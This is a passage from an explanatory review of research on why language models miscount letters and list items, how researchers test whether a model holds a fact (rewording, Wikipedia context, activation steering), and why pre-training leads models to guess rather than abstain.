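*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with up to 32 billion parameters, all newer than the *CharBench* models, which date from 2024 or earlier. When the models had to give the length of a string without thinking, accuracy fell from 97.7% for English words of one token to 46.2% for those of six or more. Words with more tokens are usually longer too, so that drop alone proves little about tokenization. Comparing English with random strings of matching lengths is more useful. Across all the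 tasks, 25 of these comparisons showed a clear difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them. Random strings break into shorter tokens, with 1.9 characters per token against 3.2 for English. Long tokens therefore seem to make some letter tasks harder, even if they matter little for counting r's.

### Looking for the count inside small models

The researchers in all these experiments inferred the cause from right and wrong answers. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked for the count itself in the activations of open models with two to nine billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "The number of p's in apple is". The correct answers were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would score 33%, and most models did little better. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" nearly every time, while the Llama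 models spread their answers about evenly.

Yet linear probes extracted the right count from the activations at the word's last token more than 80% of the time in most layers. This held for words the probes had not seen, and whether or not the model's own answer was right. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes' accuracy fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

To find out where the count gets lost, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens, which gives a rough idea of what a model would answer if it stopped at an earlier layer. Normally only the last layer's activations go through the output matrix, which turns them into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The lens applies the same matrix earlier:

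1. Run the prompt and save the activations at each layer.
2. Rescale one layer's activations as the model does before its output, and multiply them by the output matrix. This gives a logit for every token, which converts to a probability.
3. Take the probability of the wrong answer that the model eventually gives, and subtract the probability of the right one.
4. Repeat for the other layers and see where this gap widens.

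In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and then an MLP, a small network, processes each token separately. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap widened mostly in the last two layers. The final layer's attention heads added about 9 percentage points, and its MLP added about 8. In Llama 3.2-3B, almost the whole effect, about 7.5 points, came from the final MLP. Datta and colleagues conclude that late layers suppress a count the model has already computed.

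They also used activation patching, which tests whether a particular activation affects the answer:

1. Run a prompt such as "The number of a's in apple is", where the answer is 1, and save all activations. Measure how strongly the model prefers "1", as the logit of "1" minus the average logit of its two closest rivals. Call this Δ_clean.
2. Run a changed prompt, such as "The number of a's in ada is", and measure the preference for "1" again. This is Δ_corrupted.
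3. Run the changed prompt once more, but replace one activation with the one saved from the first run. The preference for "1" is now Δ_patched.
4. Compute the share restored: (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted).

If the preference is 2 in the first run, −1 in the second and 0.5 after patching, the share is 1.5/3, so this activation restores half of the difference. A share of zero means the activation contributes nothing, and a negative share means it works against the right answer. Datta and colleagues found no attention head that specialises in carrying letter information. The effects were small and scattered over many layers. One head in the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B had a share of −10% to −15%, which is consistent with suppression.

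The case for suppression has a weakness, however, because the lens results cover only prompts that the model got wrong, where the wrong answer must end up ahead by definition. The results would look much the same whether the final layer overrode a clear count or defaulted to "1" because no clear count had reached it. Switching off the suspect parts and checking whether accuracy rises would help distinguish these explanations, but Datta and colleagues did not test any fixes.

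Probes can mislead too, because a successful probe may have found stored spelling even if the model hasn't worked out an answer. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) examined 16 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They put words into a sentence containing no question, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence." Probes could still extract a word's first, last and most frequent letter. About 70% of that signal was already in the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token before any layer has processed it.

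A probe for letter counts can also beat chance from word length alone, because longer words tend to contain more of any letter. Acharya and colleagues could measure counting only with examples designed to block such shortcuts. Datta and colleagues left out control tasks because they tested their probes only on new words. That rules out memorised words but not the use of word length, which may account for some of the 80%.

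### Lists: the same trouble without hidden letters

Counting the words in a list takes letters out of the problem. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven open models how many items a pair of brackets contained. All seven got the same 1,300 prompts, with lists of 3 to 15 items. The items were common English words, rare ones, words from other languages, or random strings of consonants and digits. These are the results for four of the models:

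| Model | Typical error | Accuracy, common words | Accuracy, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Gives an even number for an odd one | 70% | 92% |
| Gemma 2-27B | Gives an even number for an odd one | 38% | 46% |
| OLMo 2-32B | Gives one of a few mid-sized numbers | 30% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | Counts too low | 43% | 54% |

Qwen 2.5-32B correctly counted every list of ten common words but only 5% of the lists of eleven, which it tended to count as twelve.

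All seven models did better on the random strings, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though each string takes about four times as many tokens as a common word. If tokenization were the cause, the random strings should have been the hardest items. Random strings are also easier to tell apart, and this advantage may outweigh some harm from the extra tokens. But it is hard to see how tokenization could explain why a model can count to ten but fails at eleven.

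When the model gave a wrong count, the true count was usually still in its activations. Probes at the position where the model produces its answer extracted the true count in 85% to 96% of these cases, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Probes trained to extract the model's actual answer did worse on the same cases, at 40% to 76%. This is better evidence of an output error than the letter-counting results, because it comes from the answer position and has more controls. However, a probe trained on lists of up to ten items predicted about ten for every longer list, so the activations do not contain a simple counter that keeps going up.

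Qwen and Gemma make the same kind of mistake, but a repair that helped Qwen helped Gemma much less. Ait Hou and colleagues traced much of Qwen's error to a late MLP and multiplied its output by −0.5, which reverses its contribution at half strength. This corrected 20% of Qwen 2.5-32B's errors on odd-length lists and 25% of Qwen 2.5-14B's, but only 5.5% of Gemma's.

Even for Qwen, the change did more harm than good, fixing 84 answers but breaking 182 that had been right. A tester who checked only the questions the model had first got wrong would have missed the broken answers. Ait Hou and colleagues also tried to predict from a model's error pattern whether the change would help, but their rule predicted almost no effect for Mistral-Small-24B, where the change corrected 28% of the errors.

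### Fixes aimed at the wrong cause

One tempting fix is to train a model on the famous question itself. Rabe and colleagues report that by November 2025 the most advanced models answered it correctly but could still fail on slight variations. Their examples come from ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini, and include a made-up word and a misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r. They suspect that developers trained the models on the answer. They picked the examples from a few attempts and give no failure rate, so we know that the weakness survived but not how common it was.

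Broader practice can also fail to improve a model's performance on related tasks. Xu and Ma trained a Llama 3 model to count a given letter in a word, using training answers that included worked steps. Its accuracy on that task rose from 34.6% to 70.4%, but its accuracy at counting how many different letters a word has fell from 57.8% to 35.0%, and at giving the word's length from 74.6% to 64.4%. The training probably did not teach the model a general ability to read letters.

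Another approach is to build the spelling into each token's embedding. Rabe and colleagues did this with a model of about 800 million parameters. Its accuracy rose from 12.6% to 27.4% at counting a letter, and from 10.3% to 16.2% at naming the letter in a given position. It scored zero at writing words backwards with or without the change, and it usually wrote the word forwards instead, so it had the letters but could not rearrange them.

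Some byte-level models do poorly on letter tasks even though they read text byte by byte. Edman and Fraser cite a score of only 54.1% on CUTE for the Byte Latent Transformer. Bolmo, a byte-level model that its developers converted from a token-based one, scored 78.6%, against 72.9% for the comparable token-based model.

Both models are hierarchical. Only a few layers at the start and end work with bytes, and the many layers in between work with larger, word-like units, because processing every byte in every layer is slow. In Edman and Fraser's experiments, this design restored much of the reading limit, and models that used bytes throughout did better than every hierarchical one. Attention mattered most. One 12-layer model with word-level processing in ten of its layers scored 0% after training on the letter tasks alone, but it scored 64% when its attention worked with bytes in all layers.

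Even a pure byte model still has to count. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, converted Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to bytes. They cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384 and then trained it further. With thinking switched off, the two versions compared as follows:

| Task | Original | Byte version |
|---|---|---|
| Spell an English word | 100% | 100% |
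| Replace a letter in an English word | 37.2% | 71.2% |
| Swap letters in an English word | 11.0% | 22.5% |
| Count characters in Chinese | 12.0% | 36.5% |
| Find the character at a given position in Chinese | 23.0% | 24.5% |

The original model could already spell every test word, so it had access to the letters. Converting it to bytes made it much better at editing letters but left it poor at counting them and finding their positions. With thinking on, the byte version scored 100% on both Chinese tasks in the table, compared with 93% and 96% for the original.

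The conversion also made the model about four to five times slower at producing text and, with thinking off, lowered its accuracy at picking out Chinese characters that sound alike from 96.5% to 57.5%. On CUTE as a whole, the original scored 89.4% with thinking on, and the byte version scored 84.0% with thinking off. Someone who only wants more accurate answers about letters would do better to switch on thinking, which needs no retraining.

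### What works, and how far the evidence reaches

The most reliable remedies spread the counting over several steps. When a model spells out a word as "s, t, r, a, w", it normally produces a separate token for each letter, and if it numbers the letters, the running total is in the text. This helps with both reading and counting. Lists benefit too. When Ait Hou and colleagues had Qwen 2.5-32B, Gemma 2-27B and OLMo 2-32B write out the items before answering, accuracy rose to between 97% and 100%.

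With Xu and Ma's standard prompt, GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly in 82.4% of their words. When it reasoned first, it was correct for nearly all of them. Models specialised in programming could write Python code that solved the tasks perfectly, but still failed when answering in plain text. Running code is the safest option for exact work, because the program counts the letters and the model only has to copy the word correctly.

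Thinking before answering is less dependable if the model does not go through the items one by one. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B does think first, yet it made the same odd-to-even errors as other Qwen models and correctly counted only 45% of the lists of common words. Larni and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromic words slightly less well with thinking (88.6%) than without (95.2%). The best of their models scored only 6.75% at copying out the passage between two character positions in a text of several hundred words.

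None of these studies tested the leading closed models of late 2026. These models often think before they answer, and many can run code, so they very probably count the letters of ordinary words correctly. It is still unknown how often they fail on odd spellings, in long texts, or with thinking switched off.

The findings about activations are even harder to apply to leading models. Researchers need access to a model's parameters to study its activations, and the letter-counting results come from models with at most 14 billion parameters. Many of those models scored near chance, so they may never have learned to count letters in one step, whereas a strong model's occasional errors could have another cause. Datta and colleagues saw no improvement between their smaller and larger models, but the largest had only nine billion parameters. Acharya and colleagues found that asking about a word's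 letters adds a signal in the late layers, and that this signal grows with model size. A late-layer fault in a model with three billion parameters is therefore a poor explanation for a leading model's mistake until someone has looked for the same fault in the leading model.

### Telling a reading limit from a counting error

A tester who finds a wrong letter count can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time, while keeping thinking and code execution off and asking for only the answer. The test needs many words, including some rare or made-up ones, because the model may have memorised the answer for "strawberry".

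| Change | If the model now succeeds | If it still fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ask it to spell the word, without counting | It can produce the letters, though perhaps not use them in a single step | A reading limit is likely |
| Ask for the same count, with each letter in quotation marks and commas in between | The tokens were probably hiding letters | A counting or output error is likely, unless the format confuses the model |
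| Replace the letters with common words, and ask how often one of them occurs | It can count that many items, so suspicion falls on the letters | A counting or output error is likely |
| Let it number the letters as it writes them out, then answer | The remedy works, but the cause stays open, because this helps with both reading and counting | The written steps should show where it went wrong |

If a model counts two r's in "strawberry" but three when each letter is in quotation marks, this suggests that it has trouble reading the letters within the word. If it still counts two, and also answers "two" when the word "red" occurs three times in a list of ten words, reading the letters is not the main problem.

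A counting error and an output error are harder to tell apart from the model's answers alone. An output error is more likely when the model nearly always answers "1", or turns odd numbers into even ones, than when its errors are spread around the true count and get larger as the count rises. For an open model, a probe at the answer position can add evidence, provided the tester checks how well word length alone predicts the count.

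Someone who only needs correct counts doesn't have to know which of the three faults is to blame, because having the model write out the letters or run code works for all of them. The distinction matters to a developer who is thinking of replacing the tokenizer, because that is expensive and won't help if the model cannot count.

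## Does the model hold the fact?

A model can count the r's in "strawberry" by spelling the word out, but it cannot work out who won a prize in 2023. It needs the fact, and a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model lacks the fact or failed to recall it.

Researchers can't look up a single fact in a model's parameters, so they infer from the model's behaviour whether it holds the fact. They can rephrase the question, show the model the text it probably learned the fact from, or steer its activations. These three tests sometimes give different results for the same fact.

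### Asking again in other words

Re-elicitation means asking the same question again in other words or settings, without adding any information. Kim and colleagues, whose survey found that few hallucination papers had tried this before calling for outside knowledge, turned it into a formal test. Let *c*₀ be the original prompt, *V* a set of variants of it, and *r*(*c*) the model's reply to prompt *c*. Every question then gets one label:

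| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| No hallucination | *r*(*c*₀) is right |
| Semantic illusion | *r*(*c*₀) is wrong, but *r*(*c*) is right for at least one *c* in *V* |
| Expressed uncertainty | No reply is right, and at least one admits uncertainty |
| Confabulation | No reply is right, and none admits uncertainty |

"Confabulation" more often means the act of inventing an answer, so "persistent error" is a clearer name for the last category.

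Anyone who can send prompts to a model can run the test:

1. Write about ten rewordings of the question that have the same answer and give no extra clues.
2. Put each one to the model in a new conversation and ask for the answer only. Turn the randomness off, so that the model always picks the most probable token.
3. Mark each reply as right, wrong or uncertain, and assign the label.
4. For a sample of the questions, add more rewordings and check that the labels rarely change.

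Kim and colleagues used 30 rewordings, three instructions and five randomness settings. Ten rewordings gave much the same labels as 30, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). The randomness settings made little difference. Llama's replies were worded identically only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time.

Here is an invented example, using the question about the Nobel Prize that Jon Fosse won:

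| Prompt | Reply |
|---|---|
| Original: Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023? | Haruki Murakami |
| Which writer received the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature? | Haruki Murakami |
| Name the winner of the Nobel literature prize for 2023. | Annie Ernaux |
| The 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature went to whom? | Jon Fosse |
| Seven more rewordings | Haruki Murakami each time |

One correct reply is enough to classify this error as a semantic illusion. If the model had said "I'm not sure" instead of naming Fosse, the label would be expressed uncertainty, and if it had named Murakami again, the error would be persistent. "Which Norwegian won the prize?" would not be a fair rewording because it adds a clue, and "What did Jon Fosse win in 2023?" would not be fair because it contains the answer.

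But a single right reply is weak evidence, because the model may have guessed. If the answer is a month and the model picks one at random each time, the chance that at least one of ten replies is right is 1 − (11/12)¹⁰, or about 58%. Right answers were uncommon among the semantic illusions. For the median question, Gemma answered correctly on 17% of the 30 rewordings and Llama on 13%. Kim and colleagues checked that the rewordings didn't make the right answer more probable on average, which rules out hidden clues but not lucky guesses.

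A tester can compare how often the model gives the right answer with how often it gives each wrong one. In the example, Fosse and Ernaux, who won the year before, each come up once, so the right answer could be luck. The tester should try more wordings before concluding that the model holds the fact. If Fosse then comes up far more often than any other name except Murakami, luck is a poor explanation.

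The opposite mistake is also possible, because a persistent error doesn't prove that the fact is missing. More rewordings might still bring out the right answer, so the share of persistent errors is an upper limit on the share of facts that no prompt can bring out. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes right answers so improbable that the model rarely gives them. Training that rewarded the model for these rare answers made it recall such facts reliably, without anyone supplying the facts. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites a harder case, in which a model ranks the right answer above the wrong ones but fails to produce it even after extensive sampling.

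### Which errors existing methods correct

Kim and colleagues used their labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The models answered questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA with no documents to consult.

Seven of the methods look for signs of uncertainty, for example in the model's wording, its activations or disagreement between repeated answers. The table gives their average results. "Missed" is the share of wrong answers that a method failed to flag, and "corrected" is the share of flagged errors that it turned into right answers. Kim and colleagues assigned the labels twice, the second time with an extra instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know".

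| | Fixable by rewording | Persistent | Admitted uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the invitation** | | | |
| Share of wrong answers | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Missed | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| Corrected | 29.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| **With the invitation** | | | |
| Share of wrong answers | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| Missed | 35.9% | 50.4% | 30.8% |
| Corrected | 30.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

The methods corrected about 30% of the flagged errors that a rewording could fix, but at most 4% of the persistent ones. This gap is large compared with the differences between methods. The methods were also best at detecting answers where the model had admitted uncertainty, which need detection least. The miss rates had standard deviations of 20 to 34 percentage points across methods, so their order is less certain.

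Inviting the models to say "I don't know" reduced persistent errors from 36% to 4%, mostly because the models admitted uncertainty instead of answering wrongly. The combined share of persistent errors and admitted uncertainty fell only from 38% to 36%. A tester who wants to know which facts a model lacks should therefore count both, since the split between them depends mostly on how readily the model abstains.

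Methods that bring in outside knowledge did better on persistent errors, correcting about 20% of them. But they still corrected more of the fixable errors, which is odd if persistent errors come from missing facts and these methods supply them. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material often did not contain the missing fact. Persistent errors may also involve more obscure facts, which are harder to find.

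The main result may seem true by construction, because a prompt-based method is unlikely to correct an error that no rewording corrects. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods had access only to the original prompt, not to the rewordings or the labels. The gap also appears with methods that do no rewording, such as those that change how the model picks its tokens.

This answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of error have different causes. The label "semantic illusion" applies to questions the model sometimes answers correctly. Almost any disturbance might produce the right answer more often on these questions than on ones the model never answers correctly, even if some of the right answers were lucky. The labels still help a developer decide whether a low-effort method is worth trying.

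### Giving the model the original text

Rewording a question may miss facts that the model could recall with a small hint. *On the Tip of the Tongue* tests for such facts by supplying only the first token of the right answer and letting the model write the rest. As a control, it also supplies the first tokens of wrong answers that are of the same type and about equally probable.

Calderon and colleagues give a much larger reminder. They show the model the text that leads up to the fact in a Wikipedia article, since models have very probably read Wikipedia in training. One of their facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. These are the tasks for that fact:

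| Task | What the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The start of the article, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | Nearly the same text, ending in a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question, in two wordings | Only a question about which bassist formed the band with the three others | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse question, in two wordings | Only a question about which band Paterson formed with them | Love and Money |

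The direct and reverse questions also have multiple-choice versions. The model answers every question eight times. If *c* answers are correct and *i* are incorrect, the grade for question *q* is *g*(*q*) = *c*/(*c* + *i*). Calderon and colleagues then define two terms:

- A model encodes a fact if *g*(*q*) is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks that include the article's text.
- A model knows a fact if *g*(*q*) is above 0.5 on all four questions without the text.

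They always measure encoding with thinking off, because a model that thinks might work out the answer from other facts. They measure knowing both with and without thinking. This gives five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | – |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
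| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

Someone could apply this to facts of their own:

1. Find a passage that the model probably read in training, and cut it just before the fact. The answer must not appear earlier in the passage or be easy to guess from it.
2. With thinking off, have the model complete the passage eight times. Then replace the last, incomplete sentence with a question and repeat.
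3. Without the passage, ask for the fact in both directions and in two wordings each. Do this eight times per question with thinking off, and again with thinking on.
4. Calculate the grades and read off the profile.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which were among the leading models at the time, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But without thinking they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them (the paper gives both 25–33% and 26–34%), and with thinking they still failed on 11% to 12%. Recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors.

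For small models, though, missing knowledge is still a likely explanation of a wrong answer. Gemma 3 had encoding failures on 85% of the facts with one billion parameters and on 23% with 27 billion. Recall failures became more common as the models got larger and peaked at 33% with thinking. This makes sense, because a model can only fail to recall a fact that it has stored.

The encoding test could overestimate what a model holds, since a passage of about 100 words can help it guess the fact. Calderon and colleagues tried to leave out facts that were easy to guess. A tester can check for guessing by running the completion task on passages about events after the model's training ended. Any correct answers on these passages must be guesses or inferences, so their share gives a rough idea of how many of the model's other correct answers are also guesses or inferences.

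### Rare facts and reversed questions

Models make more mistakes about obscure subjects. Researchers usually attributed this to a lack of capacity, but Calderon and colleagues found that recall explains more of it in the leading models. They compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Most visited pages | Least visited pages | Gap |
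|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 points |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |

If a model like this gives a wrong answer about a little-known band, the band's obscurity is poor evidence that the model lacks the fact. The gap in encoding was much larger for small models such as Gemma 3 4B.

Recall also depends on the direction of the question. Berglund and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to answer questions that start from B, a failure known as the reversal curse. A model might correctly name Paterson as the bassist who formed Love and Money, but fail to name the band Paterson formed. On WikiProfile, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question was direct and 74% when it was reversed.

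The disadvantage on reversed questions disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice. Nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed versions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

The multiple-choice results show that the model holds the fact in some form, but not that it stored the link both ways. One of the choices is "Love and Money". With that name in the prompt, the model can use the fact in the original direction by checking whether Paterson was the band's bassist, so it doesn't need a link from Paterson to the band. The question itself also rules out another choice, "Friends Again".

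Either way, a reversed question is a useful check. In the Nobel example, a model that names Murakami as the winner but correctly says what Fosse won in 2023 holds the fact. Rewording the original question could not reveal this, because only the reversed question mentions Fosse.

Calderon and colleagues also compared questions that closely follow the article with more natural wordings, and found no significant difference in 104 statistical tests. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that rewording could fix most errors, because the two teams measured different things. Calderon and colleagues compared overall results for two styles of wording. If style A produces the right answer to one question and style B to another, the averages are equal even though the wording mattered both times. Kim and colleagues looked at each question separately and needed only one rewording to succeed.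 Rewording is therefore worth trying on a particular error, but there is little reason to expect one style of question to work better in general.

### Why thinking helps with single facts

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but did not know without thinking, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The gains were largest where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking raised recall of rare facts by 20.1 percentage points and of popular facts by 11.3. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

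This is surprising at first, because naming a bassist takes no reasoning. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so one of eight is more likely to be right by chance. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, for example by recalling which clubs in Manchester hosted new bands and concluding where Oasis first played. Or it might bring up related details that help the model recall the fact itself.

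With thinking, these models often went from a few right answers in eight to nearly all right. More varied answers would not make a model right more consistently, which leaves inference and recall as possible explanations. Calderon and colleagues favour recall because thinking helped mainly with encoded facts and because each question concerns a single fact. However, a model that has encoded one fact about a band has probably encoded related ones too, so inference may still contribute.

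The result does not extend to every kind of thinking. When Calderon and colleagues told the Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters to reason step by step, the models more often got at least one answer right but became less consistent. More varied answers would produce this pattern. A tester who uses thinking to look for a recall failure should therefore ask several times and check whether thinking makes the right answer reliable.

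### Steering and confident errors

Simhi and colleagues used activation steering, which adds no facts, to check their own way of separating known facts from unknown ones. The procedure needs access to the model's activations:

1. Ask each question six times, once with randomness off and five times with a little randomness. If all six answers are right, treat the fact as known. If none is, treat it as unknown. Leave out the rest.
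2. Ask the questions about known facts again with a different text in front of them, and collect the ones that the model now gets wrong.
3. Record activations at the last token of the answers. Subtract the average for wrong answers from the average for right ones to get a direction *v*.
4. Add *αv* to the activations while the model answers questions that played no part in calculating *v*. Choose the strength *α* on a separate set of questions.
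5. Count how many wrong answers become right. Do the same for unknown facts, with a direction calculated from errors on those, and check that right answers stay right.

Even harmless changes to the prompt caused errors on known facts. Llama 3.1 8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt began with an instruction to be truthful and accurate. Across the three models, such changes made 4% to 14% of answers about known facts wrong.

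Steering corrected between 7% and 23% of these errors, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt. It corrected between 2% and 7.5% of errors on unknown facts. The gap was usually clear, but in the weakest case, a setting for Gemma 2 9B, the rates were 7.3% and 4.9%. At these rates, steering can't determine whether a model holds a particular fact.

Another problem is that Simhi and colleagues produced the errors on known facts by changing the prompt for questions the models could otherwise answer, so steering may have worked by undoing the effect of that change. They acknowledge that naturally occurring errors may have other triggers. Their "unknown" group may also contain many recall failures of the kind Calderon and colleagues describe, because a model that can name the bassist only after reading the article would fail all six times.

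Simhi and colleagues then sorted errors by how certain the model was. That gives two axes, knowledge and certainty, and four kinds of error:

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fact known | Certainty misalignment: the model confidently gives a wrong answer although it can give the right one | Hesitation: the model can give the right answer but wavers and gives a wrong one |
| Fact unknown | Uninformed guess: the model confidently invents an answer or repeats something false that it learned | Informed hedging: the model gives a wrong answer with little confidence |

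They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the next most probable one, and semantic entropy (how much the meaning varies between repeated answers). For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts had certainty above the threshold.

That is a share of the errors on known facts, not of all errors. If the model gets 10% of the known questions wrong and is certain in 30% of those cases, confident errors affect 3% of the known questions. A system that abstains or calls a search tool only when the model is uncertain would still miss them.

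The confident errors don't seem to be noise. With Llama and one set of questions, the confident errors under two different prompts had an overlap (shared errors divided by all errors in either set) of about 26%, compared with 5% for equally large random samples of its errors. Different models rarely made the same errors on facts that both held, with an overlap of only 9% to 16%. A list of questions that one model tends to get wrong despite holding the answer is therefore of little use for another model.

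### Three meanings of "knows"

The three tests give very different shares of missing knowledge:

| Test | The model holds the fact if | Share of facts it seems to lack |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording (Kim and colleagues) | At least one reply is right | 36–38% of wrong answers, for models with 8 and 12 billion parameters |
| Original text (Calderon and colleagues) | Most answers are right after it reads the text leading up to the fact | 2–5% of all facts for leading models, 23% for Gemma 3 27B |
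| Six plain attempts (Simhi and colleagues) | All six answers are right; it lacks the fact if none is | 29–32% of TriviaQA questions and 60–64% of Natural Questions, for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters |

Part of the difference arises because some percentages are shares of the errors and others are shares of all questions. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and 38% of its 40 errors remain however the question is reworded. That is about 15 questions, or 15% of the total. The models and questions also differ. The same model may hold most of the facts in TriviaQA but far fewer of those in Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries.

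The three definitions would classify the same behaviour differently, even with the same model and questions. If a model named Bobby Paterson whenever it had the start of the article, but never otherwise, Calderon and colleagues would say that it encodes the fact and has a recall failure. Under Simhi and colleagues' procedure, it would score zero out of six, so the fact would count as unknown. Kim and colleagues would call the error persistent, because the article is added information.

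The best definition depends on the decision. A developer who wants to know whether better prompts could replace a search tool should use rewording, since users won't type in the start of a Wikipedia article. Someone deciding whether to train a larger model should use the original text, because adding capacity to store facts won't solve the main problem if the smaller model already encodes them. Steering is mainly useful to researchers who want to check a classification over many questions.

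All three tests also depend on the grader. Simhi and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the answer key exactly. When they read 40 supposed errors, they found one that was essentially right. Exact matching can wrongly reject far more answers after a model has been trained further. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 TriviaQA questions that a model had answered correctly before such training but incorrectly, by exact match, after it. In 77.3% of them, the only fault was that the answer had the wrong format or too many words. With four example questions and answers added to the prompt, the model answered 90% of the 300 correctly. A developer who took all 300 for lost facts would have tried to teach the model facts it already knew.

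### Beyond Wikipedia

Leading models hold nearly all the facts in WikiProfile, but Calderon and colleagues say that this finding may not generalise. Models are unusually likely to know facts from Wikipedia, because developers value it as training data and other websites repeat much of its content. Even the least visited pages in the sample cover subjects that someone thought worth an encyclopedia article. The facts also come from the pages' opening summaries, which probably contain the best-known information about each subject.

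For a company's internal records, or events after the training data end, missing knowledge remains the obvious explanation. Local news, specialist manuals and the details of scientific papers fall between these extremes, and the WikiProfile results provide little evidence of how much of that material a model has stored. A developer who works with such material can use the same method to test a model on it. Profiling a leading model on all of WikiProfile costs about $500, and using fewer questions or repetitions would cost less.

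The result is harder to interpret outside Wikipedia, because the tester often can't know whether the model was trained on a document. If the model completes passages from a manual correctly, and does much better than on similar passages it cannot have seen in training, it probably holds those facts. If it fails, the fact may be missing, or the model may have learned it from a text with different wording, which would make this passage a poor cue.

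## Why a model guesses instead of saying it does not know

Missing knowledge doesn't explain why a model makes up a date when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, since it could answer "I don't know" instead. To reduce such errors, a developer needs to know what causes them.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training makes models produce plausible falsehoods, and that later training fails to correct this because most tests reward guessing. They made the argument in a September 2025 preprint and in a revised version published in *Nature* in April 2026. The claim about pre-training rests on a mathematical proof. The claim about later training is causal, and the evidence for it is more mixed.

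### Why pre-training leads to false statements

The proof compares writing sentences with judging them. In a task that Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid", half of the test sentences are valid and half are errors picked at random, such as wrong birthdays. Any language model can act as the judge, because it gives every sentence a probability. If there are |*E*| possible errors, the judge accepts a sentence whose probability is above 1/|*E*| and rejects the rest. The model's own rate of false statements then has a lower limit:

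err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is the share of test sentences the model misclassifies, and |*V*| is the number of valid sentences. The last term, *δ*, measures poor calibration as the difference between how often the model writes sentences it rates above the threshold and how often such sentences occur in the training data.

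The judge can go wrong in two ways, and both lead to false output:

1. It accepts an error. The model has then given that error a fairly high probability, so it will sometimes write it.
2. It rejects a valid sentence. A calibrated model writes low-rated sentences about as often as they occur in the training data. But there are few valid sentences, and each low-rated one has a tiny probability, so most of this output has to be errors.

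The factor of 2 appears because each kind of sentence makes up half of the test. Each birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If a well-calibrated model misjudges 10% of the test sentences, at least 19% of its answers are false.

A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the bound, because such a model has a large *δ*. But pre-training keeps *δ* small, since a model that systematically gives some sentences too much or too little probability could predict the training text better by correcting this. Adding more "I don't know" replies to the training data doesn't solve the problem, because the people who wrote them didn't have the same gaps in their knowledge as the model.

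The bound therefore applies to models that have only been pre-trained. OpenAI rejects the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because further training can make a model abstain more often than people do in its training text.

### What facts seen once can reveal

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. They build on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birthday mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, then roughly a fifth of further mentions would probably concern people whose birthdays aren't in the data. A model can't infer those birthdays from patterns, so if it names a date, it will nearly always be wrong.

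In this result, the number of facts that appear only once in the training data is a sign of how many others are missing from it. The result is easy to misread as a claim that models get those one-off facts wrong.

With *N* training examples and a share *sr* of one-off facts, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

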